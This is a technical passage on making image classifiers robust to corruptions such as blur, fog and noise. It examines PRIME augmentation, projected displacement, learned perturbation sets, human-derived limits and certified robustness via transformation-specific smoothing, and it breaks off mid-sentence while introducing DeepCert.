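Blurring and sharpening can both be written as a filter that changes nothing plus some added weights. In a single row of pixels, the filter that changes nothing has weights (0, 1, 0). Adding (0.3, −0.6, 0.3) gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which blurs the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1. Adding the opposite numbers gives (−0.3, 1.6, −0.3), which sharpens the same edge by exaggerating it to 0, −0.3, 1.3, 1.

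The warp moves pixels and leaves their colours alone. Write $r = (r_1, r_2)$ for a position in the picture, with both coordinates running from 0 to 1. The new picture takes its colour at $r$ from a nearby position:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x\big(r + \tau'(r)\big), \qquad \tau'(r) = \sum_{i,\,j \ge 1} \sin(i\pi r_1)\,\sin(j\pi r_2)\;\beta_{i,j}$$

The sum includes only pairs with $i^2+j^2 \le K_\tau^2$. Each random coefficient $\beta_{i,j}$ has variance $\sigma_\tau^2/(i^2+j^2)$, so fine ripples are weaker than broad ones. All the sines are zero at the borders, so the borders stay in place. If only the first term is present, with a sideways coefficient of 0.05, the centre of a picture 224 pixels wide takes its colour from a point about 11 pixels away. Halfway between the centre and a corner, the distance is half that.

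The colour map depends only on a pixel's own value:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K_\gamma} \beta_n \odot \sin\big(\pi n\, x(r)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that red, green and blue each have their own coefficients. With the single term $n = 1$ and a coefficient of 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.6 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.93, while 0 and 1 don't change.

Each formula has a strength $\sigma$ and a smoothness parameter $K$. At $\sigma = 0$ the picture is unchanged, whatever the value of $K$. A larger $K$ allows less smooth changes: a bigger filter, finer ripples, or a colour map that sends similar colours to very different ones. Modas and colleagues used these settings:

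| Change | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | $K_\omega = 3$, $\sigma_\omega$ up to 4 | $K_\omega = 3$, $\sigma_\omega$ up to 4 |
| Warp | $K_\tau = 100$, $\sigma_\tau$ within calculated limits | $K_\tau = 500$, $\sigma_\tau$ within calculated limits |
| Colour map | $K_\gamma = 10$, $\sigma_\gamma$ up to 0.01 | $K_\gamma = 500$, $\sigma_\gamma$ up to 0.05 |

To save memory on ImageNet, the program uses only 20 consecutive values of $n$ for each colour map, starting at a random point.

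### From the formulas to a training picture

The full model allows any sequence of these changes and any weighted sum of the results. For a picture $x$ it is the set

$$\mathcal{T}_x = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \; g_1^i \circ \cdots \circ g_m^i(x) \;:\; g_j^i \in \{\omega, \tau, \gamma\},\ \lambda_i \in \mathbb{R} \Big\}$$

where the small circle means that the program applies one change to the result of another. To draw a training picture from this set, PRIME uses a more restricted procedure:

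1. Start from the clean picture and choose, with equal chances, a filter, a warp, a colour map or no change.
2. Draw a strength between zero and the maximum, draw the random coefficients, and apply the change.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 twice on the result, which completes a chain of three.
4. Make two more chains in the same way, each starting from the clean picture.
5. Draw four random weights that are at least zero and add up to 1, and use them to average the clean picture and the three altered ones.

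If a pixel has the value 0.5 in the clean picture and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 in the altered ones, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give it a final value of 0.58.

AugMix has the same structure, but it fills the chains with a short list of standard operations instead of PRIME's three random families. Modas and colleagues say that averaging keeps the result close to the original, but it only tends to do so. All combinations of weights are equally likely, so the clean picture's weight is 25 per cent on average and below 5 per cent for about one training picture in seven.

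### Why the filter's numbers are Gaussian

The formulas don't specify how often each filter, warp or colour map should occur. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a researcher states the constraints and picks the highest-entropy distribution that satisfies them. That distribution favours no outcome more than the constraints require.

The entropy of a list of transformations with probabilities $p_i$ is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Four equally likely transformations have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one occurs 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) uses entropy to argue that choosing training transformations purely at random gives more diversity than favouring some according to the network's loss, a measure of its errors.

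For the filter, let $w_1, \ldots, w_k$ be the entries of the random grid, with $k = 9$ for a 3 × 3 filter. The only constraint is on their expected squared size:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2\Big] = k\sigma^2$$

Many distributions satisfy it. For example, each entry could be $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal chances, but then only $2^9 = 512$ different filters would ever occur. To find the density $p$ with the most entropy, one maximises $-\int p \log p$ with a multiplier for each condition: $a$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, and $b$ for the expected size. Setting the derivative to zero gives

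$$-\log p(w) - 1 - a - b\sum_i w_i^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(w) \propto \prod_{i} e^{-b w_i^2}$$

The density is a product with one factor per entry, so the entries are independent. Each factor is a bell curve centred on zero, with variance $\sigma^2$ to meet the constraint. The least biased choice is therefore a grid of independent Gaussian numbers.

No density $q$ with the same expected squared size has higher entropy than $p$, because the entropy of $p$ exceeds that of $q$ by $\int q \log (q/p)$, which is never negative. Modas and colleagues derive the same result from the equipartition theorem of statistical physics.

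The variances in the warp formula follow from the same calculation with a different constraint. Fixing the expected value of $\sum (i^2+j^2)\,\beta_{i,j}^2$, which gives fine ripples more weight, makes the variances proportional to $1/(i^2+j^2)$.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-C

For the main test, Modas and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it further with PRIME. The table shows the results on ImageNet and ImageNet-C.

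| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 38.1 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

(The paper's breakdown by corruption gives 39.2 per cent for standard training, and its 15 values support that figure.)

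PRIME has the best score of any single method. AugMix was also trained with a consistency loss, which penalises a network for producing different outputs for differently altered versions of one picture. PRIME was trained without this loss to save computing. Modas, Rade and colleagues (2022) also list a version of PRIME with the loss in *PRIME augmentations*, their code repository. It reaches 56.4 per cent on corrupted pictures but only 75.3 per cent on clean ones.

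PRIME's advantage over DeepAugment comes from strong corruptions. At severity 1 the two methods score almost the same, with 68.9 per cent for PRIME and 69.0 for DeepAugment. At severity 5 PRIME scores 37.6 per cent and DeepAugment 32.1. Leaving out severity 5, where the subject sometimes can't be made out, reduces PRIME's average lead from 2.4 points to about 1.6. An engineer whose cameras rarely produce badly damaged pictures would notice little difference between the methods.

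PRIME's lead over AugMix is less secure on the small images of CIFAR-10-C. The paper reports 89.8 per cent accuracy for PRIME and 88.6 for AugMix, but the repository lists 89.0 for PRIME, which reduces the lead to 0.4 points.

### What each formula contributes

PRIME has three separate parts, so the researchers could train with any subset of them. They trained a ResNet-18 this way on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, without the consistency loss. The figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly.

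| Changes used in training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 88.0 |
| Filter | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| Warp | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.0 |
| Colour map | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 86.9 |
| Filter and warp | 64.5 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Filter and colour map | 67.5 | 77.2 | 55.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 |
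| Warp and colour map | 63.3 | 74.7 | 57.4 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 87.1 |

The three changes are not equally important, although Modas and colleagues call them all essential. The filter alone brings 14.4 of the 19.1 points gained. Leaving out the filter reduces the gain by 5.5 points, leaving out the colour map by 4.3, and leaving out the warp by only 1.3. Nearly all the improvement in bad weather comes from the filter.

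Accuracy on noise rises from 27.3 to 78.8 per cent, although nobody added noise to the training pictures. The colour formula may explain this rise. When $n$ is near 250, the sine almost reverses sign between one of the 256 brightness levels and the next. Neighbouring pixels that look identical but differ by one level can then shift in opposite directions, turning faint texture into visible grain. At full strength, with 20 terms, the typical shift is about $0.05 \times \sqrt{20/2} \approx 0.16$. This is between the standard deviations of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severities 2 and 3, although averaging with the clean picture reduces the shift.

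This would explain why PRIME's colour-changed pictures can look like noisy ones. Modas and colleagues followed the rule against training on noise, and left out a fourth primitive, random additive noise, for that reason. But the network was still trained on something similar to noise, so the result is not evidence that it can handle a kind of damage absent from its training.

### Choosing the strengths

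The researchers set most of the maximum strengths by eye, so that the subject stayed recognisable. For the warp, they used limits that earlier work had calculated to keep the picture from folding over itself.

They then tested how much the choice of strengths matters by multiplying them all by a factor $\alpha$ and training a new network for each value, 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 20 times on ImageNet-100. As $\alpha$ rose from near zero, corruption accuracy went up and clean accuracy went down. Beyond a certain point both declined slightly. On ImageNet-100 corruption accuracy peaked at about $\alpha = 1$, the strength the researchers had chosen by eye to keep images recognisable. On CIFAR-10 it peaked at about 0.2, so the strengths chosen this way were about five times too high for the best corruption accuracy.

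*Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) uses a statistical criterion instead of such judgements to choose the settings. A ResNet-50 trained with its tuned version of Mixup reached an mCE of 68.4, compared with 76.7 without augmentation. PRIME's hand-picked settings gave a much better score, but the two methods alter pictures in different ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well automatic tuning would work for PRIME.

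Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on the camera. With the consistency loss, PRIME raised accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures from 49.7 to 71.6 per cent and lowered it on clean ones from 88.0 to 85.9. If a share $p$ of a camera's pictures is as corrupted as the benchmark's and the rest are clean, PRIME reduces the total number of mistakes when

$$21.9\,p > 2.1\,(1-p)$$

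that is, when more than about 9 per cent of the pictures are corrupted. An outdoor camera in a wet climate might well exceed that, while one in a well-lit warehouse might not.

### PRIME and later methods

In their survey, Wang and colleagues single out PRIME as an especially effective augmentation method. The most useful later comparison comes from Vaish and colleagues, who trained every ResNet-50 from scratch under the same conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Sine waves" is Vaish and colleagues' own method, which handles the pictures with added waves in a separate part of the training.

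| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| PRIME | 72.1 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| AugMix and sine waves | 75.6 | 50.6 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| PRIME and sine waves | 74.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

PRIME's corruption accuracy is almost six points lower here than in the original paper, and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points below that of standard training. The original network benefited from earlier training on ordinary pictures. With these figures, PRIME would be more accurate overall than standard training only if more than about 26 per cent of a camera's pictures were corrupted, so how PRIME is used matters as much as its formulas.

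The table also shows that adding sine waves to PRIME improved its results on all three corruption benchmarks and on clean pictures. In a separate test with single-frequency noise, Vaish and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with PRIME was still vulnerable at low and at middle-to-high frequencies.

Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2023), in *HybridAugment++*, combine the coarse structure of one training picture with the fine detail of another. They report better results than PRIME on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and similar results on ImageNet-C-bar. On ImageNet-C their mCE is worse, at 65.8 against PRIME's 57.5. They also criticise PRIME because it needs tuning by hand for each dataset, and because the pictures it produces resemble the test corruptions, which may break the spirit of the rule against training on them.

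PRIME has probably also lost its lead on small pictures. It beat AugMix by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100-C, while Siedel and colleagues beat AugMix by 8.2 points in their own tests by training on repainted computer-generated pictures. The comparison is indirect, because the networks and training differ and Siedel and colleagues had a million extra pictures.

On ImageNet-C, a newer network can match PRIME without this kind of augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify* reports an mCE of 53.6 and a clean accuracy of 84.0 per cent for ConvNeXt-base trained with a modern general-purpose recipe. A ResNet-50 trained with the same kind of recipe had an mCE of 66.5, so PRIME's 57.5 is still a considerable improvement for that older network.

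### What a partial model makes possible

Apart from its scores, PRIME is useful because researchers can test and adjust its parts. Removing the colour map, for example, lowers accuracy on noise from 78.8 to 58.5 per cent, and changing a single setting trades clean accuracy for robustness. DeepAugment also produces varied pictures, but it uses deliberately disturbed networks, so nobody can tell from its design which changes it will produce.

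The method is also fast enough to run during training. On ImageNet-100, it took 1.27 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. Even with only one altered copy of each picture, made in advance, accuracy on the corrupted pictures was about 65 per cent, higher than AugMix's 60.7 per cent.

We can also use the formulas to work out some of what the set covers before training a network. A 3 × 3 filter reaches one pixel in each direction, so a chain of three reaches three pixels and acts like a single 7 × 7 filter. Such a chain can't produce a motion blur 15 pixels long, so the training pictures can only imitate one through warps and averaging. This may be one reason PRIME does comparatively badly on some blurs.

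The filter and the colour map apply the same rule everywhere in the picture, and the warp only moves what is already there, so none of them can add the opaque patch that a leaf or mud on the lens leaves in one corner. Real fog is also a problem because its effect depends on distance, while the colour map treats two pixels of the same colour alike, however far away the objects are.

Consistent with this reasoning, PRIME lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 66.4 to 59.2 per cent under ImageNet-C-bar's checkerboard corruption, which hides parts of the picture. PRIME raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on full ImageNet by two points under the same corruption, so its effect here is unreliable. For dependable protection, the engineer would have to add an augmentation that covers parts of the picture, and could tell this in advance from the formulas.

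### The formal set also contains unrecognisable pictures

Modas and colleagues present $\mathcal{T}_x$ as a model of changes that preserve the picture's meaning, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. The weights $\lambda_i$ can be any real numbers, and if they are all zero, the result is a black rectangle.

This follows from their choice of set, which they call an additive group, meaning that the sum or difference of any two members is also a member. Subtracting a picture from itself leaves zero everywhere, so every such set contains the black picture. The set of recognisable versions of a frog can't be an additive group, because it doesn't include the black picture.

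The training procedure avoids the worst cases by using weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and by limiting the strength of the changes. People set those limits by looking at examples. The formulas can therefore be used to generate altered pictures, but not to test whether a given change preserves the label. The published formulas also don't fully specify how to generate the pictures. At the maximum filter strength of 4, the sum of the nine random entries has a standard deviation of 12. In an evenly grey area with a value of 0.5, the filtered value would typically be off by about 6, although valid values run from 0 to 1. The result must then be clipped or rescaled, but neither the filter formula nor the published algorithm includes that step.

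### Maximum entropy depends on the description

Which distribution of corruptions is "least biased" depends on the quantities used to describe them. Take a change that multiplies a picture's brightness by a factor between 1 and 4. If only these limits are known, the distribution of the factor with the most entropy is uniform, and half of all draws exceed 2.5. A photographer would describe the same range as 0 to 2 stops, where each stop doubles the brightness. The distribution over stops with the most entropy is also uniform, but only 34 per cent of its draws exceed a factor of 2.5.

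The choice of constraint also matters. For the colour map, Modas and colleagues first gave higher frequencies smaller variances, as they had for the warp. The resulting colour changes were almost imperceptible, so they made all the variances equal. This was a sensible practical decision, but they based it on how the images looked rather than on a principle.

For the filter, the constraint fixes the size of the random grid, whereas the intended strength is the size of the change to the picture. The two are connected only by an inequality:

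$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega' * x\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|x\|_1^2 \;\mathbb{E}\,\|\omega'\|_2^2$$

For one colour channel of an evenly grey 224 × 224 pixel picture, ignoring the borders, the right-hand side is about 50,000 times the left. The same filter strength can therefore distort different pictures by very different amounts.

PRIME also draws the strength itself at random, between zero and the maximum. The distribution of its filters is then a mixture of many Gaussians, which by the calculation above has less entropy than a single Gaussian of the same expected squared size. These departures from the maximum-entropy principle don't undermine the measured accuracy, but they weaken the claim that the principle explains it. The experiments compare PRIME with other methods and its parts with one another, but they don't test whether the maximum-entropy distribution matters, for example by replacing the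 Gaussian numbers with uniform ones of the same variance.

### How much of the real set PRIME covers

Modas and colleagues write that their model can "cover a large part" of the distortions that preserve a picture's meaning. They can't calculate how large that part is without a description of the whole set, so they rely on benchmark accuracy and on the cosine distances between pictures made with PRIME and those in ImageNet-C, both of which depend on corruptions that somebody has already listed.

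Two of their own results suggest that much remains uncovered even there. DeepAugment added 4.9 points to PRIME's accuracy on ImageNet-C, so it must supply something useful that the three formulas lack. When the researchers used just eight unlabelled corrupted pictures to re-estimate the averages inside a network trained with PRIME, its accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures rose from 71.6 to 75.3 per cent. This step would have had little to correct if training had made the features fully insensitive to those corruptions.

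## Defining explicit sets and proving robustness within them

PRIME's formulas generate altered pictures, but they don't specify which changes a classifier must withstand. Other researchers define an exact set of changes, then test whether a classifier gives the right answer for them, or even prove that it does. If the classifier is right on every change in the set, the engineer doesn't need to know how often each one occurs, but does need to know how the set was chosen and which changes it leaves out.

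### Scoring a change by its direction

Pixel distance can't separate safe from unsafe changes because it ignores direction. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore measure how far a change moves a picture towards other classes, and call the result projected displacement. A direction $u$ is unsafe for a picture $x$ if a large enough step along it changes the correct answer. Write $g(x,u)$ for the distance at which the answer changes. The score of a change $\delta$ is

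$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(u \cdot \delta,\, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where the outer maximum runs over all unsafe directions. The projection $u \cdot \delta$ is the distance that $\delta$ covers along $u$, and a movement away from the other class counts as zero.

Suppose each picture consists of only two numbers, the clean picture is at (0, 0), and the only unsafe direction is along the first axis, where the boundary is 2 away. The change (0, 10) doesn't move the picture along that axis, so it scores 0. The change (1.5, 0) covers three quarters of the distance to the boundary and scores 0.75, although it is less than a sixth as long. The change (3, 0) crosses the boundary and scores 1.5.

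With the true boundary, every change that alters the correct answer scores more than 1, so the set of changes scoring at most 1 excludes them all. But it can also exclude many harmless changes. For example, if the other class occupies everything beyond a straight line 2 away, diagonal directions are unsafe too. The change (0, 10) then scores 2.5, even though it runs parallel to the line.

Nobody knows the true boundary, so the researchers estimate it from training photographs. They pick 50 varied photographs from each ImageNet class. The direction from a picture to a photograph of another class is certainly unsafe, and they assume that the correct answer changes halfway along it. In the example, a photograph at (4, 0) would put the boundary at 2. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so each picture has 999 × 50 = 49,950 of these directions.

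With a limit of 1, the condition for a photograph $\tilde{x}$ of another class is $u \cdot \delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x}-x\|$. Some algebra turns this into

$$\|\delta\| \le \|(x+\delta) - \tilde{x}\|$$

The set therefore contains exactly those altered pictures that are at least as close to the original as to any of the 49,950 photographs. Each photograph creates a flat boundary midway between itself and the original, and the set is the overlap of the regions on the original's side of these boundaries. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, so their overlap is convex too. Attack programs repeatedly have to bring a picture that has been changed too much back into the set, and convexity makes this easy.

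One weakness of the rule is that it still relies on pixel distance. Repainting a 3 as an 8 on the speed sign moved the picture by at most 34.6. If the values in two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3, the photographs are about 116 apart and the assumed boundary is 58 away. The repainted sign then scores at most 0.6, well inside the set. The distance between photographs of different classes reflects how whole pictures differ, so it is a poor guide to whether a small change alters the correct answer.

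### Projected displacement on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 types of corruption at five severities, each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared these corruptions with unsafe changes, which turn one photograph into another of a different class. Many corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so no limit on that distance could separate the two groups. Projected displacement could separate most corruptions from the unsafe changes, as could DreamSim, a similarity measure based on a network fine-tuned on human judgements.

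The table shows the scores for one photograph of a lionfish, with corruptions at severity 5. The researchers set each limit at about half the average score of the unsafe changes.

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ distance (limit 0.5) | Projected displacement (limit 1) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe change | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
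| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Projected displacement admits strong noise but excludes the brightened picture, and DreamSim does the reverse. Both exclude severe fog and snow, which matter to an engineer with outdoor cameras. The test also favours projected displacement, because the unsafe changes in the comparison replace the whole photograph, as do the directions that define projected displacement. It therefore doesn't show whether projected displacement would detect a change to part of the photograph, such as a repainted sign.

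Projected displacement has the advantage over DreamSim of needing only labelled photographs, not a trained network. Users can also add what they know about the task. For example, one variant counts only changes inside the object's outline, which lowered the score of a background-only corruption from 1.4 to 0.

The researchers attacked existing classifiers within part of the set, using small changes that also had low projected displacement. The best classifier kept 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent when the attack could use any change of the same $\ell_\infty$ size. Because these accuracies were measured by attack, they are upper bounds and not guarantees.

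### Learning a set from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, take the boundary from examples of the corruption itself. They collect pairs that consist of a clean picture and an altered copy, and train a generator $g$ on them. The generator takes a clean picture $x$ and a list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and produces an altered picture. The learned set is

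$$S(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The ball of radius $\epsilon$ is as simple as the one in adversarial research, but it contains codes instead of pixel changes. One code might produce fog and another defocus blur, with mixtures in between. During training, a second network takes both pictures of a pair and outputs a code, and the generator must rebuild the altered picture from that code. A penalty keeps the distribution of codes close to a bell curve, so that a ball of moderate size can hold many of them.

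Wong and Kolter set two conditions for a good set:

- **Necessary subset:** for a real pair $(x, \tilde{x})$, the set contains a picture within a small error of $\tilde{x}$. A worst-case test over the set then doesn't miss the real corruption.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** random draws from the set give $\tilde{x}$ a high enough probability. The draws are then useful as augmentation.

Successfully training the generator provably bounds both errors, but neither condition requires every picture in the set to keep its label. The set of all possible pictures would satisfy the first condition perfectly. The second condition discourages such a broad set, which would spread the probability too thinly, but it can't rule out a few pictures whose correct label has changed.

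For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions at severity 5. The closest picture in the set had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for a random one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers they then trained in several ways. The worst-case columns give accuracy after a program had searched the set for the most damaging code.

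| Training | Clean | The 12 corruptions | Three other corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| AugMix | 92.0 | 68.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 16.8 |
| The corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

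Training on the learned set worked better than training directly on the corrupted pictures used to train the generator, even when tested on clean pictures. It also helped on three corruptions left out of training, but these came from the same blur, weather and digital groups as the 12 used in training. AugMix scored lower, but it had not trained on those 12 corruptions, so the comparison is not fair.

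The choice of radius matters as much as the generator. Half of the codes for corrupted pictures lay within 3.9 of the centre, and three quarters lay within 10.2. Even a ball of radius 10.2 therefore leaves out a quarter of these codes, although other codes inside it may produce similar pictures.

The method doesn't require a formula for the corruption, so it can learn from real photographs. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, and trained networks to label the materials in them. At the largest radius, training on worst cases from the learned set gave 35.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 27.1 per cent for training directly on the photographs. On the original photographs, direct training was better, at 45.2 per cent compared with 41.7 per cent.

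An engineer with a fixed camera could collect pairs of pictures, one in clear weather and one in fog. But if a car appears in the clear picture and not in the foggy one, the generator may learn to remove cars as part of adding fog. The set would then include changes that alter the correct answer.

### Limits measured on people

A set can also end where people begin to make mistakes. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* requires that a change which doesn't affect people's answers should not affect the classifier's either. To compare changes of different kinds, the researchers use a score of visual change,

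$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. The researchers set $\Delta_v$ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They prefer this score to the corruption's settings because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening may reveal an object in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph.

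About 2,000 people took part through an online labour platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight changes to ImageNet photographs, including frost, defocus blur and JPEG compression. For each change, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers in total. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

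The researchers sorted the pictures by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For ImageNet, this limit was 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.94 for JPEG compression, 0.91 for Gaussian noise, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for random colour changes. They also measured how much a picture could change before people's individual answers changed. This second measure needs no correct labels and can give a much stricter limit, such as 0.28 for contrast.

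These limits are specific to one task and one set of images. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the limit for JPEG compression was 0.60 instead of 0.94. An engineer whose camera reads signs would therefore have to repeat the experiment with signs. The limits also depend on the amount of data, since an experiment with few answers can miss a small drop in accuracy.

The ImageNet-C severities for brightness go beyond the range that people tolerate, while those for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost don't cover all of it. A classifier could therefore do well on those three corruptions and still fail on pictures in which people easily recognise a car.

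None of the 13 classifiers the researchers checked met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, but this doesn't mean they failed badly. Under Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. To pass, the drop plus a safety margin of about one percentage point had to be zero or less. Even a perfect score on the noisy pictures would not have passed, because it would have raised accuracy by only 0.47 points.

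In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 14 corruptions, covering the range from the original picture to complete loss of visible information. They found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had shown. Some corruptions affected people in similar ways, so fewer experiments could be needed. Both studies estimate a classifier's performance from random samples, so neither proves that the classifier is right on every change people tolerate.

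### Proving robustness to blur

For some corruptions with a simple formula, such as Gaussian blur, researchers can prove that no setting within a range changes the classifier's answer. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) do this in *TSS* with transformation-specific smoothing, which adds random amounts of the same corruption to the picture before classifying it.

Let $\alpha$ be the square of the blur's radius. Blurring a picture by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ gives the same result as blurring it once by $\alpha + \beta$. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4, for example, equals a single blur of radius 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. The method uses this property as follows:

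1. Draw a random blur $\varepsilon$ from an exponential distribution with mean $m$, apply it to the picture, and ask an ordinary network for the label.
2. Repeat this many times and return the most frequent label, $A$. This procedure is the smoothed classifier.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of $A$ and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other label.
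4. Calculate the largest extra blur that can't change the winner.

If the incoming picture already has a blur of $\alpha$, the network receives a total blur of $\alpha + \varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Total blurs below $\alpha$ no longer occur, and the probability density of all others grows by a factor of $e^{\alpha/m}$. In the worst case for $A$, the network had answered $A$ on all the blurs that no longer occur, which had a total probability of $1 - e^{-\alpha/m}$. The new probability of $A$ is then at least

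$$e^{\alpha/m}\big(p_A - 1 + e^{-\alpha/m}\big) = 1 - e^{\alpha/m}(1 - p_A)$$

Any other label can reach at most $e^{\alpha/m}\,p_B$. So $A$ is certain to stay ahead if

$$\alpha < -m \ln(1 - p_A + p_B)$$

With $m = 10$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the limit is $-10 \ln 0.02 \approx 39.1$, which corresponds to a blur radius of about 6.3 pixels. The result covers every blur up to that radius, including untested ones.

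Li, Rimanic and colleagues drew 100,000 random blurs for each picture and allowed a 0.1 per cent risk that the estimated probabilities were wrong. Unlike a mathematical proof, the guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it.

### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds over the whole range. The table shows results for 500 ImageNet pictures. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network after an attack program searched for the worst setting. That network classified 74.4 per cent of clean pictures correctly.

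| Change | Certified accuracy (%) | Smoothed classifier on clean pictures (%) | Ordinary network under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 6 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 8.2 |
| Brightness, up to ±40% | 70.0 | 72.2 | 18.4 |
| Rotation, up to ±30° | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, up to ±30% | 26.4 | 50.8 | 49.8 |

The guarantee comes with a small loss of clean accuracy for brightness and a large one for rotation and scaling. For rotation and scaling, the ordinary network's accuracy under attack was also higher than the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack on rotation was 37.8 per cent, about the same as the ordinary network's, so its main advantage there is the guarantee.

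The result depends on the strength of the random blur, $m$. To certify a radius of 6 with $m = 10$, the network must give the same answer on at least 98.6 per cent of the random blurs. With $m = 5$, the threshold rises to 99.96 per cent, which no picture met.

Rotation needs more work because turning a picture by 15 degrees twice doesn't give quite the same pixels as turning it by 30 degrees once. Each turn has to estimate new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise instead of random rotations, and certify a small $\ell_2$ ball around the picture at each of many angles. They also calculate how far the picture can move between neighbouring angles. If every intermediate picture lies inside one of the balls, the guarantee covers the whole range. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and the same probabilities as above, the radius of each ball is

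$$\frac{0.5}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.99) - \Phi^{-1}(0.01)\big) \approx 1.16$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Certifying one ImageNet picture took between about 200 and 2,000 seconds.

These results hold only for the exact formulas certified, so they may not cover the images a camera produces. The certified brightness change adds the same amount to every value without clipping, so 0.8 can become 1.2. A camera would clip that value to 1.0 and lose detail in the bright areas. An overexposed photograph can therefore fall outside the certified set even if its brightness increased by well under 40 per cent. Similarly, the blur certificate covers Gaussian blur but not the streaks left by a moving car.

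### Checking the network's own calculations

Other methods follow a whole set of pictures through the network's calculations instead of adding random changes. This is easiest when the set has flat sides. *DeepCert*, a method for checking image classifiers, uses such a set for haze. *DeepCert* (2021) replaces each value $x$ by

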